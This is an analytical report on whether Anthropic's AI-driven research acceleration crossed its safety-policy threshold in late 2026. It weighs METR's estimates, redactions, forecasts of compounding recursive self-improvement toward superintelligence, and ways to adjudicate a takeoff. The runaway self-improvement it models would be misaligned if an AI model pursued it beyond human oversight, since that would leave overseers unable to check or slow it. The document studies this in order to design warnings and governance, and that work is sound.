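The 1.4 is harder to explain away. METR offers two interpretations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the rise since October 2025 is a correction and the 1.9 is too high. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case including their scores could distort the comparison. If Anthropic's newest models determine the recent rate in both calculations, the whole field used to improve about 36 percent faster than Anthropic did (1.9 / 1.4), and part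 of Anthropic's speedup would be catching up with the field.

This matters for the threshold because Anthropic's policy doesn't specify whose progress counts. The measured pace is just short of double if the policy means Anthropic's own models, and well short of double if it means the best models from any developer.

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

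The true acceleration could be higher or lower than METR's estimate, partly because of the period it used for comparison. Claude was already helping with some engineering in 2025. If this sped up progress in the earlier period by 10 percent, the current pace is about 2.1 times what it would be without AI's help (1.9 × 1.1). METR also warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. If progress in a normal period is 10 percent faster, the factor falls to about 1.7 (1.9 / 1.1). These corrections are small, but either could decide whether Anthropic is above or below its threshold.

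Anthropic's newest models also answer more and more of its benchmark questions correctly, so the scores that determine the recent pace depend on a few difficult questions.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table describing in general terms what it had seen.

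Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible, since a rival that knew which part of training was improving fastest would know where to put its own researchers. But the redactions make some of the conditions in Anthropic's policy harder to check than others. Readers can see the main estimate of the pace and argue about it. They can't see METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, which Cotra notes were redacted by Anthropic. The policy also requires that the pace be likely to keep rising. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks.

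METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Brinsa writes, more harshly, that the public "got the verdict without the evidence". That is a little unfair, since the index estimates are evidence that progress has sped up. But they don't show that AI caused the speedup, and for that claim outsiders have only METR's word and a rough percentage.

### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

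Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, contains a preliminary prospectus for investors. A company can amend this document until the registration takes effect, and Anthropic did so a week later with *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that the amendment added third-quarter results and new text on AI safety. On November 6, Cotra wrote that Anthropic had said in the filing earlier that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

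Anthropic probably knew METR's conclusions when it filed the amendment on November 2. METR published its assessment three days later, and Anthropic had to read the drafts before then to decide what to redact. Chan and Huamani report that the company did not immediately comment on the assessment when the Associated Press asked.

On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. In the model's system card, where the company reports its safety tests, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold. The next day it amended the prospectus again and declared the threshold met, based on the models it expected and the overall rate of progress.

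The two statements can both be true, because a system card covers one model, while the policy also lets Anthropic count an acceleration that it only expects. Suppose its models used to gain 15 points a year, so the threshold is 30 points a year. A measured pace of 28.5 points a year, 1.9 times the old one, doesn't meet it. But if Anthropic expects its next model to add 10 points in three months, the expected pace is 40 points a year, and the company can declare the threshold met without having released any model that meets it.

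Expected models are also the part of the determination that outsiders can check least. METR saw forecasts for a future model but could not describe them in detail. Anyone who wants to test the declaration will have to wait until the expected models exist and then see whether the pace more than doubled.

Anthropic made the declaration in its prospectus, which invites suspicion because a prospectus is meant to sell shares as well as disclose risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the company's core business plan, and reports that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. An investor could therefore take the declaration as good news. But the threshold is part of a safety policy, and if Anthropic had decided it was met, it would have had trouble justifying a prospectus that still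 said "imminently". The wording also became stronger within days of METR's report, and outsiders can't tell how much METR's findings, new internal results or the lawyers contributed to the change.

### Whether 1.9 is enough

If Anthropic had relied on its measured pace instead of expected models, meeting the threshold would depend on how one interprets the requirement to double and how much of the acceleration one attributes to AI.

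The simplest reading compares the current pace with the old one. The ratio is 1.9, but the confidence interval easily includes 2, and METR rounds the figure to "around twice".

Under a stricter reading, only AI's contribution counts. The pace has risen by 0.9 times the old pace, and AI's 80 percent share of that increase is 0.72. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old pace.

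Anthropic's policy has a second baseline, the pace expected now without AI's help. If AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, other factors account for 0.18, and the pace without AI would be 1.18. The actual pace, 1.9, is about 1.6 times that.

The table applies all three readings to METR's estimates, always with an AI share of 80 percent.

| METR's figure | Pace now / old pace | Old pace plus AI's part | Pace now / pace without AI |
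|---|---|---|---|
| All developers included | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Bottom of the confidence interval | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Top of the confidence interval | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

To reach 2, the measured pace must be 2 times the old pace on the simplest reading, 2.25 times if only AI's part counts, and about 2.7 times if the comparison is with the pace without AI. The main estimate is below all three thresholds, but the top of the interval is above them.

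The last column also depends heavily on AI's share of the extra progress. If AI were responsible for only half of it, the measured pace could never reach twice the pace without AI, however large the acceleration. At ten times the old pace, for example, AI would have added 4.5 and other factors 4.5, so the pace without AI would be 5.5 and the ratio only 1.8. A dispute over whether AI's share is 80 percent or 45 percent can therefore matter more than one over whether the pace has risen 1.9-fold or 2.5-fold.

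These calculations are rougher than they look. METR's 80 percent refers to the acceleration now, while the 1.9 is an average since October 2025, when other factors probably mattered more. The pace without AI might also have fallen below the old pace as ideas became harder to find. If it had fallen to 0.9 times the old pace, the actual pace would be 2.1 times the pace without AI, and the outcome would depend on the simplest comparison, which gives 1.9.

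The published measurements do not show whether Anthropic had doubled its pace by the end of October, but they make it easy to believe that the company expected to. Its policy lets it act on expectations, so the declaration was reasonable. Waiting for a measured speedup safely above 2 would have defeated the purpose of an early warning.

### Cotra's argument

Cotra had reached the same view four days before Anthropic did. She hadn't worked on METR's assessment or seen the unredacted version. METR had found that the pace had about doubled and thought AI was the main reason the faster pace was continuing, so Cotra concluded that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed the threshold.

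That conclusion follows if one accepts METR's rounded figure and the simplest comparison. If the second baseline also has to be doubled, for the reasons above, the conclusion is less clear. But the cause only has to be plausible, a low standard that METR's tentative 80 percent surely meets.

The more original part of her post concerns how much AI must be helping individual researchers if it has doubled the pace overall. She reasons as follows:

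1. Capabilities depend on training compute and on better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. She uses a range of 2 to 3 times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power doesn't change, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Labour then has to become 4 to 9 times as productive (2² to 3²).
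3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes more help than reaching it did, and after several months of this the necessary uplift may be about 10.

Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and doing everything faster, including thinking, reading and talking. This is usually a bigger gain than replacing each researcher with a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. She doubts Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

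She is reassured about the estimate because Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models. This is weak support, because people tend to overestimate their uplift. Redwood Research guessed that the fourfold gain staff reported in March was really about 1.55. If staff are exaggerating by the same factor now, the real uplift is about 4.7, near the bottom of the range needed just to start doubling the pace. Anthropic estimated in April that doubling would take an uplift of about 40. Staff reports of 12 are far below that, so either the company has since changed its mind about how much uplift a doubling requires, or it expects much more help from its next models.

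The rise in reported uplift from 4 to 12 may also have done no more than hold the pace steady.

She extrapolates that superintelligence could be less than a year away if the acceleration compounds. A simple calculation illustrates how it could be that close. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress at the old rate, and its pace doubled. Suppose every further two years' worth of progress doubles the pace again. The next two years' worth, at four times the old pace, would take six months. The following two would take three months, then six weeks, and so on, so all the later steps together would fit into one year. If the pace instead stayed at double, Anthropic would make only two years' worth of progress in that year.

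METR's data contain only one doubling, which fits both versions. Cotra says the assessment is probably the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. That could be true even if the extrapolation is wrong, because even a modest chance of compounding would make the finding important.

### Other responses

Mowshowitz agreed that the situation was grim but was surprised that anyone found it surprising. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration either. That makes METR's finding somewhat more credible, because people who expect little acceleration have less reason to read it into ambiguous data.

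He notes that a twofold speed-up has arrived several months earlier than in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid takeoff, and that by naive extrapolation full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. He also cites Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads, in which Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Todd's extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work already automated.

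Mowshowitz also thinks METR was implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. He may be right, but METR's own uncertainty is a reason for caution. The index alone gives an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and after seeing everything, METR would still not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The comparison isn't exact, because METR's overall judgment has to cover more kinds of error than a statistical interval does, but the redacted evidence evidently didn't settle the question for the people who read it.

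The sceptics mostly accept that Anthropic's scores rose faster but dispute what that means. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic was late to a change OpenAI made in 2024. METR's lower figure for all developers gives this some support, but that figure should be about 1 rather than 1.4 if catching up were the whole explanation. Dprkay redrew the graph with one jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times the old one afterwards. If only the 80 percent of that increase attributed to AI is counted, the pace would be 1.5 (1 + 0.8 × 0.63). On that view, Anthropic's pace was well below the threshold in October, though AI had still sped up its progress by half.

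Tadepalli's objection, that chips for experiments explain much of the acceleration, is probably the most damaging to the case based on measured progress. If AI accounts for 45 percent of the acceleration, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.4. Rijo reports that spending $5 billion on short-term computing power turned Anthropic's operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third. Much of that capacity may have gone to customers, but it could also have let Anthropic run many more experiments.

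Naam's complaint that benchmarks exaggerate progress on real work applies here too. METR limited its estimate to well-specified tasks and called the link to broader real-world capability uncertain, but Anthropic's threshold concerns AI capabilities in general. If its models are improving twice as fast as before on tasks with checkable answers, but at the old rate at choosing research directions, someone has to decide how to weight the two.

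### What the declaration obliges Anthropic to do

The clearest consequence of the determination is that Anthropic must now get an outside review of any risk report it redacts too heavily for readers to judge. It does not have to stop training models. METR's review of the August report, which was voluntary, pointed out that "less than 2" meant 1.97. A reviewer of a later report could clarify redacted claims in the same way.

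This duty applies only to risk reports, so it doesn't require Anthropic to release the evidence behind METR's separate assessment of acceleration or the forecasts behind Anthropic's own determination. An outside reviewer who sees the evidence can tell the public whether to trust a conclusion, but the public still can't check the conclusion itself.

Anthropic has promised to delay development when no competitor will soon have a comparable model. That promise is unlikely to apply, because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is close to Anthropic's best public model. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also made clear in the prospectus that it would admit embedded evaluators but would otherwise slow down only together with the rest of the industry. On November 30 it announced a delay of at least six weeks, which goes somewhat further.

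## Weighing the evidence and settling disputes

METR's assessment persuaded Cotra that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Tadepalli started from the same assessment but credited AI with less than half of the acceleration. People who accept the same measurements can still disagree this much because they weigh them differently, mean different things by the claim, or expect different things to happen next.

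### Combining indicators

Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. Statisticians call the ratio of those two probabilities the likelihood ratio. Suppose a capability index would show a jump 60 percent of the time if AI progress had sped up, and 20 percent of the time if it hadn't, because of luck or changes to the tests. The ratio is then 3. By Bayes' rule,

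new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Someone might start with odds of 1 to 4, or 20 percent, that progress has sped up. If the jump is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, seeing it raises the odds to 3 to 4, or 43 percent. A second, independent indicator of the same strength raises them to 9 to 4, or 69 percent. But if the second indicator reflects the same evidence as the first, the odds should stay at 3 to 4, because raising them again would count that evidence twice.

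Two indicators are independent here if someone who already knew whether progress had sped up couldn't use one to predict the other. Two indexes made mostly of coding problems aren't independent, because a company that trains harder on code will raise both. Suppose that after a jump on the first index, the second would jump 90 percent of the time if the claim were true and 60 percent of the time if it were false. The second jump would multiply the odds by only 1.5, raising the claim's probability from 43 to 53 percent.

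The main findings of November 2026 overlap heavily. METR took its main published estimate from Anthropic's index, Cotra's post started from METR's conclusion, and Anthropic had the same internal data when it made its declaration. METR's judgment adds something to the index, because METR also saw evidence that readers can't, but the four findings are much closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Treating them as four independent signs of a speed-up, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise a probability of 20 percent to 95 percent. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss is a better second indicator, because a different company measured it on different models.

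Companies also choose what to publish. Suppose a laboratory tracks ten independent indicators, each with the same 60 percent chance of a jump if progress has sped up and 20 percent chance if it hasn't, and publishes only one that jumped. It will almost always have a jump to publish if progress has sped up, but it will also have one 89 percent of the time if progress hasn't. The ratio falls from 3 to 1.1, and the published jump raises the probability of a speedup only from 20 to 22 percent. A company can avoid this by naming its indicators in advance and reporting all of them, including those that don't jump. Each of those has a ratio of 0.5 (40 / 80), which on its own would lower the probability from 20 to 11 percent.

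The same observation can be strong evidence for one claim and nearly worthless for another. Observing a doubled pace is much more likely if progress has sped up than if it hasn't. But it is about as likely after a single step up in pace as in the first year of a takeoff, so it barely helps distinguish those two. Chan and colleagues recommend reading their indicators in combination, partly because some pairs are more informative together. For example, they would worry more if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while staff also found more defects in its work than if only one of these changes occurred.

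Nobody has observed a takeoff, so the top half of every likelihood ratio, the chance of seeing the evidence if a takeoff has begun, is a guess. The chance of a false alarm is easier to estimate, because there are records from years when AI could hardly help with research. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 without much help from AI, so a doubling alone isn't strong evidence that AI caused it.

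People can also reason correctly from the same evidence and reach different conclusions because they started from different odds. Evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 9 raises a starting probability of 20 percent to 69 percent, but raises one of 1 percent to only 8 percent. If evaluators publish the ratio along with their conclusion, readers can apply it to their own starting odds and critics can say which number they dispute.

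### How much proof each use needs

A probability of 43 percent may be plenty for one decision and too little for another. If acting needlessly costs F, and failing to act when it was necessary costs M, acting is worthwhile once the probability exceeds

F / (F + M)

Suppose that preparing unnecessarily, such as by hiring evaluators and tightening security, does 1 unit of harm, and being unprepared for a real takeoff does 9. Preparing is then worthwhile if the probability of a takeoff is above 10 percent. Suppose also that halting AI development unnecessarily does 6 units of harm, and failing to halt when necessary does 4. A halt is then worthwhile only above 60 percent. A 43 percent probability therefore justifies preparing but not halting, while 69 percent justifies both. If counting one indicator twice raised the estimate from 43 to 69 percent, it would lead to a mistaken halt.

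The harm values used here are invented, and people disagree far more about the real harms than about any measurement. Someone who thinks an unchecked takeoff could kill everyone might rate the harm of failing to halt at 54 instead of 4, which lowers the standard for a halt to 10 percent. People who argue over whether the evidence is "sufficient" may agree about the evidence and disagree only about how harmful failing to halt would be.

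Waiting for more evidence can also leave too little time to act. In the earlier example of compounding with r = 1.5, the shortening doubling times would be fairly convincing after about a year and a half. By then software would be 16 times as efficient as at the start, and less than a year would remain before the model's curve becomes infinite. If safeguards took a year to build, a government that waited for that evidence would finish them too late. Governments should start slow measures while the evidence is still weak, and keep the demanding standard for measures they can take quickly.

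A halt also needs less proof if it expires after a set time unless renewed. With a three-month limit, a needless halt might do 1 unit of harm instead of 6, which would lower the standard in the example from 60 to 20 percent. Those deciding whether to renew it would have three more months of evidence. They would also need a rule for when to stop renewing, since a company that has halted produces no new models to measure.

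### Five causes of dispute

One way to find the cause of a dispute is to ask each side what it would conclude if the other side's numbers were right. If their conclusions would stay the same, better numbers won't settle the dispute, and the two sides are probably arguing about a definition.

| Cause | Example | Remedy | How the remedy can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Does AI that writes most of a company's code count as RSI? | Criteria fixed in advance | The criteria are exact but measure the wrong thing |
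| Baseline | Was Anthropic's earlier pace unusually slow? | A named adjudicator, who picks the comparison period before seeing new scores | One side rejects the adjudicator |
| Data | What is in the evidence that Anthropic redacted? | Sealed access for a second team | The public still has to trust both teams |
| Attribution | How much of the acceleration came from chips? | Joint analysis by opponents | Neither side can get the records |
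| Forecast | Will the pace double again? | Forecasting questions with written resolution rules | The answer comes too late |

In a joint analysis, opponents agree on the method and write down what each expects before anyone calculates the results. This would suit the dispute over chips. METR and Tadepalli could estimate how fast Anthropic would have improved without AI's help, first with the chips it had and then with only the chips it would have bought without AI. They might find that they mostly disagree about which estimate to call "AI's contribution".

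Sealed access works best if two teams see the same confidential records and submit their estimates before comparing them. Chan and colleagues also want governments to set up confidential reporting of figures such as how companies divide their computing power, and possibly to publish only industry totals. Totals protect trade secrets, but they can hide a takeoff at one company. If three companies gave equal computing power to research agents and one of them tripled its amount while the others changed nothing, the total would rise by only two thirds.

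A forecasting question has to be specific enough that nobody can argue about the answer afterwards. One example is whether the best Anthropic model to finish training by October 31, 2027 will score at least 45 points more on the company's index than the best one a year earlier. Anthropic's models used to gain roughly 15 points a year, so the doubled pace would bring about 30 points and another doubling about 60. The rules would have to specify who computes the scores, which version of the index they use, and what happens if the newest model answers almost every question correctly or if Anthropic stops training for part of the year.

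If someone who expects compounding gives this question a 50 percent chance of a yes and a sceptic gives it 5 percent, a yes should multiply an onlooker's odds in favour of the first forecaster by 10. A no should shift the odds towards the sceptic by a factor of only 1.9 (95 / 50). The sceptic would need a no on several such questions to win the argument, so it makes sense to write a series with deadlines a few months apart.

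### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft tried to define by contract when OpenAI would have reached AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the idea to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is hard to check for any particular model. The Information later reported that a 2023 agreement defined AGI financially, as the point when OpenAI's systems could earn its earliest investors the maximum profits due to them, about $100 billion. The financial definition is more exact, but a useful product could meet it without being able to do most human work, and a highly capable system could fail to meet it because it lost money.

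In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft added an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or 2030, whichever came first. Both companies had money at stake in the timing. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* points out that OpenAI had an obvious reason to announce AGI as soon as possible and Microsoft an equally obvious reason to slow the process down.

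The arrangement lasted six months, and the panel apparently never ruled on anything. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both read this as the end of the AGI clause. When OpenAI welcomed the public to "the AGI era" five months later, doing so no longer affected what it owed Microsoft.

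An adjudicator for takeoff could fail in the same ways as this panel, which could only check a declaration OpenAI had already made and so could do nothing if the company kept quiet. OpenAI's announcement gave no criteria, deadline or standard of proof by which outsiders could judge a ruling. The two companies with money at stake could also amend the contract when the question became inconvenient, and they did. A panel on takeoff would need the power to open a case itself, and rules that the companies it judges can't rewrite.

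### Dating recessions

In the United States, a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when recessions began and ended. It defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that is spread across the economy and lasts more than a few months. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, the committee looks at monthly figures including income, employment, spending and industrial production, with no fixed weights. An extreme reading on one criterion can partly make up for a weak one on another. The committee called the slump of early 2020 a recession because it was so deep and widespread, even though it might prove brief.

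Since 1980, the committee has taken 4 to 12 months to announce that a recession had started, about 7 on average, and 8 to 21 months to announce that one had ended, about 15 on average. It announced the 1990 and 2020 recessions only after they were over, and the 2001 recession in its final month. The committee waits deliberately, "to avoid any doubt" and to let agencies revise their data. Frankel explains in *What's in a recession* that it puts being definitive ahead of being the fastest. The committee has never changed a date it announced.

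Some objections come from inside the committee. Romer and Romer (2019), who were both members, show in *NBER Business Cycle Dating* that the NBER's criteria and data have changed repeatedly over the past century. They would like statistical methods to play a larger part, and suggest redefining a recession as a rise in economic slack, the gap between what the economy produces and what it could produce. That might be a better definition, but nobody can observe what the economy could have produced. Anthropic's second baseline, the pace it would expect without AI's help, can't be observed either.

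Romer and Romer check the NBER's dates with a model in which the economy switches between expansion and recession, and they estimate the probability of each. Researchers could fit a similar model to AI progress, with a slow state and a fast one, and report the probability of the fast state every month instead of waiting until they were sure. But the estimates would be much less reliable, because the American economy has switched dozens of times and AI progress has sped up perhaps once or twice.

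A committee like the NBER's would suit historians who want to know when a takeoff started, but it would be too slow to serve as an alarm. If efficiency first doubled in six months and r were 1.5, software would be more than twice as efficient after the committee's average 7-month delay and about 8 times as efficient after 15 months. The NBER can wait because nobody has to act on its announcements, and for the same reason people have little reason to pressure it.

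### Declaring health emergencies

By contrast, the World Health Organization's (WHO) declarations are meant to make governments act. Its Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" if an event is extraordinary, puts other countries at risk through international spread, and may require a coordinated response. A committee of experts advises the Director-General, who makes the decision. The table shows how quickly the declaration came in four cases.

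| Emergency | Committee first met | Declaration | Delay after first meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | January 22, 2020 | January 30, 2020 | 8 days |
| Mpox, 2022 | June 23, 2022 | July 23, 2022 | 30 days |
| Mpox, 2024 | August 14, 2024 | August 14, 2024 | None |
| Ebola, 2026 | May 19, 2026 | May 17, 2026 | Declared 2 days before |

An independent panel later concluded that COVID-19 had probably met the criteria for an emergency declaration by January 22, eight days before WHO made one, as Tandon reports. The delay mattered less than how governments responded to the declaration. Most didn't act on it, so the panel called February 2020 a "lost month", according to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*. Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021) adds that governments had failed to grasp that the declaration was WHO's highest level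 of alert.

By the second meeting of its emergency committee on mpox in 2022, WHO (2022) had counted 14,533 cases in 72 countries, but the committee still reached no consensus. A narrow majority opposed declaring an emergency, according to EATG's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency* (2022). Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one anyway, the first declaration made without the committee's endorsement. He said the process showed that the tool for declaring emergencies "needs to be sharpened", as Infection Control Today's *Without consensus, WHO declares monkeypox global health emergency* reports. A rule requiring consensus would have let a divided committee delay the decision indefinitely.

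The Ebola declaration of 2026 is probably the best model for an early warning of takeoff. A laboratory confirmed the virus on May 15, according to WHO Africa, and Tedros declared an emergency two days later, before the emergency committee had met. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) goes through the written criteria one by one, although the Democratic Republic of the Congo had only eight confirmed cases and WHO admitted significant uncertainty about the true number. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and two patients with no apparent link had been found in Uganda's capital. Both observations are much more likely in a large hidden outbreak than in a small one. WHO had also listed a confirmed case in Kinshasa that turned out to be negative. It corrected the statement the same day but kept its conclusion, which didn't depend on any single case.

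WHO also now has two levels of alarm. Tedros found that the Ebola outbreak was not a "pandemic emergency", the new and highest level, and the committee agreed (WHO, 2026). AI companies and governments could similarly separate "AI progress has probably sped up because of AI" from "progress is compounding". The first claim would justify preparation, and only the second might justify a halt. WHO can also end a declaration, as it did for the 2022 mpox emergency after about nine and a half months (*Mpox IHR Emergency Committee*) and for the 2024 one after nearly 13 months (*Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024*).

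Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) says that WHO must consult the affected country first, but if the two can't agree within 48 hours, another procedure lets the decision go ahead. A company accused of a takeoff could likewise have a right to respond without being able to stall the decision. WHO's advice against travel restrictions wasn't binding, and the article reports that within days the United States banned travellers from three African countries and Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same three. Even a fast, well-reasoned declaration doesn't guarantee a sensible response, so the duties that follow from declaring a takeoff need as much advance work as the criteria for declaring one.

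WHO can rely on a laboratory blood test for Ebola that both sides of a dispute accept, but a takeoff adjudicator would have no comparable test for whether AI progress is speeding up AI research.

### Voting on the Anthropocene

Geologists spent 15 years deciding whether human activity had begun a new epoch, the Anthropocene. According to *The Anthropocene* (2024), a statement from the International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS), a working group started in 2009 and submitted its proposal in October 2023, dating the start of the epoch to around 1950. The responsible subcommission voted from February 4 to March 4, 2024, and rejected the proposal by 12 votes to 4, with 3 abstentions. The IUGS upheld the result on March 20.

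The dispute was mostly about how to define the Anthropocene. Some critics accepted that people had changed the planet but thought the change had started with farming or the industrial revolution. Others objected that an epoch shorter than a human lifetime didn't belong beside units that span thousands or millions of years. Philip Gibbard, a voting member, preferred to call the Anthropocene an "event", a looser term that needs no exact starting point. More data couldn't have changed the subcommission members' minds, because they weren't disputing the data. When the working group asked for time to add more results from its lake sediment, they replied that the evidence was already clear.

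Those who lost the vote then challenged the procedure. According to Hill Heat's *Scientific Leaders* (2024), the subcommission's chair, Jan Zalasiewicz, argued that the vote lacked a quorum because the 12-year term limit left only five members eligible. Martin Head, a vice-chair, told the magazine Eos that the vote had excluded important new results. The IUGS answered that the people running the vote had followed the rules and had already extended the discussion by a month. Zalasiewicz and Head had stepped back from running the vote because Zalasiewicz had once led the working group. Such disputes are hard to settle after the result, because everyone knows which side each ruling would favour. A body that judges takeoff should fix its membership, quorum and deadline for new evidence before anyone submits a claim.

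Several geologists also objected to naming an epoch before knowing what would follow it. Gibbard told Eos, "Geologists don't deal with the future, just the past." The word "takeoff" raises the same difficulty because it implies that acceleration will continue. One could avoid much of this difficulty by declaring only that AI had made progress faster by a certain date, without naming the month the speedup began or promising that it would last.

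A ruling on a definition is also easy to misread. In the University of Vienna's *Statement on the IUGS Anthropocene Decision*, researchers express concern that the leading geological bodies, the IUGS and ICS, were negating the evidence of human impact. In their joint statement, however, the two bodies called the Anthropocene "an invaluable descriptor of human impact" and expected people to keep using the term. If a panel ruled that a doubled pace of AI progress was not yet a takeoff, some people would conclude that nothing had happened. The panel should therefore publish its ruling together with what it accepts about the pace and its causes.

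### Who could declare a takeoff

A declaration is evidence, and its weight depends on the speaker's incentives. Suppose a company that wants to impress investors would declare a takeoff 80 percent of the time if one had begun and 40 percent of the time if not. Its declaration has a likelihood ratio of 2. A company that would have to halt development if it declared a takeoff might declare one 50 percent of the time if one had begun and 5 percent if not, for a ratio of 10. Silence from the first company is stronger evidence against a takeoff than silence from the second. It reduces the odds to a third of what they were (20 / 60), while the second company's silence reduces them to about half (50 / 95).

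An AI company has the best data and could speak first. It may announce a takeoff early to raise money, attract researchers or persuade rivals to slow down together, or late to avoid regulation and its own safety commitments. Anthropic describes another reason for secrecy: whoever carries on while others pause could take the lead. Anthropic had reasons to speak early and reasons to wait in November 2026, so its declaration should get a ratio between the two examples. A company's declaration is most useful to trigger outside checks, because a company that declares too early would then have to defend its figures.

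Evaluators such as METR have interests too, even though they don't sell models. A dramatic finding brings them attention and donations, while the risk of losing access or credibility gives them a reason to wait for overwhelming evidence. Publishing probabilities on a regular schedule would reduce both pressures, because evaluators wouldn't have to decide when to speak.

A government can compel a company to produce its records, if the law allows, and can attach duties to a declaration that a takeoff has begun. Officials might declare early to justify new powers or spending. They would probably declare late more often, because a declaration could alarm the public, unsettle markets and oblige them to restrain companies they see as national assets in a race with other countries. A law could counter this delay by requiring officials to publish a decision within a fixed number of days after an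 evaluator reports that the criteria have been met, and to give reasons if they decide against declaring.

An international body would have the most authority in countries that don't trust one another's companies. But it would depend on its members for money and data, so it would hesitate to accuse a powerful one. WHO's experience suggests that past criticism can make such a body less hesitant, since WHO acted much faster on Ebola in 2026 than on COVID-19 in 2020. But WHO can learn of an outbreak from hospitals and neighbouring countries, while Anthropic warns that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. Anthropic also notes that countries needed decades to build the inspections and trust behind earlier arms control treaties. An international body set up now would at first have to rely on evaluators already inside the companies, and it would contribute mainly by applying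 the same criteria to American and Chinese laboratories.
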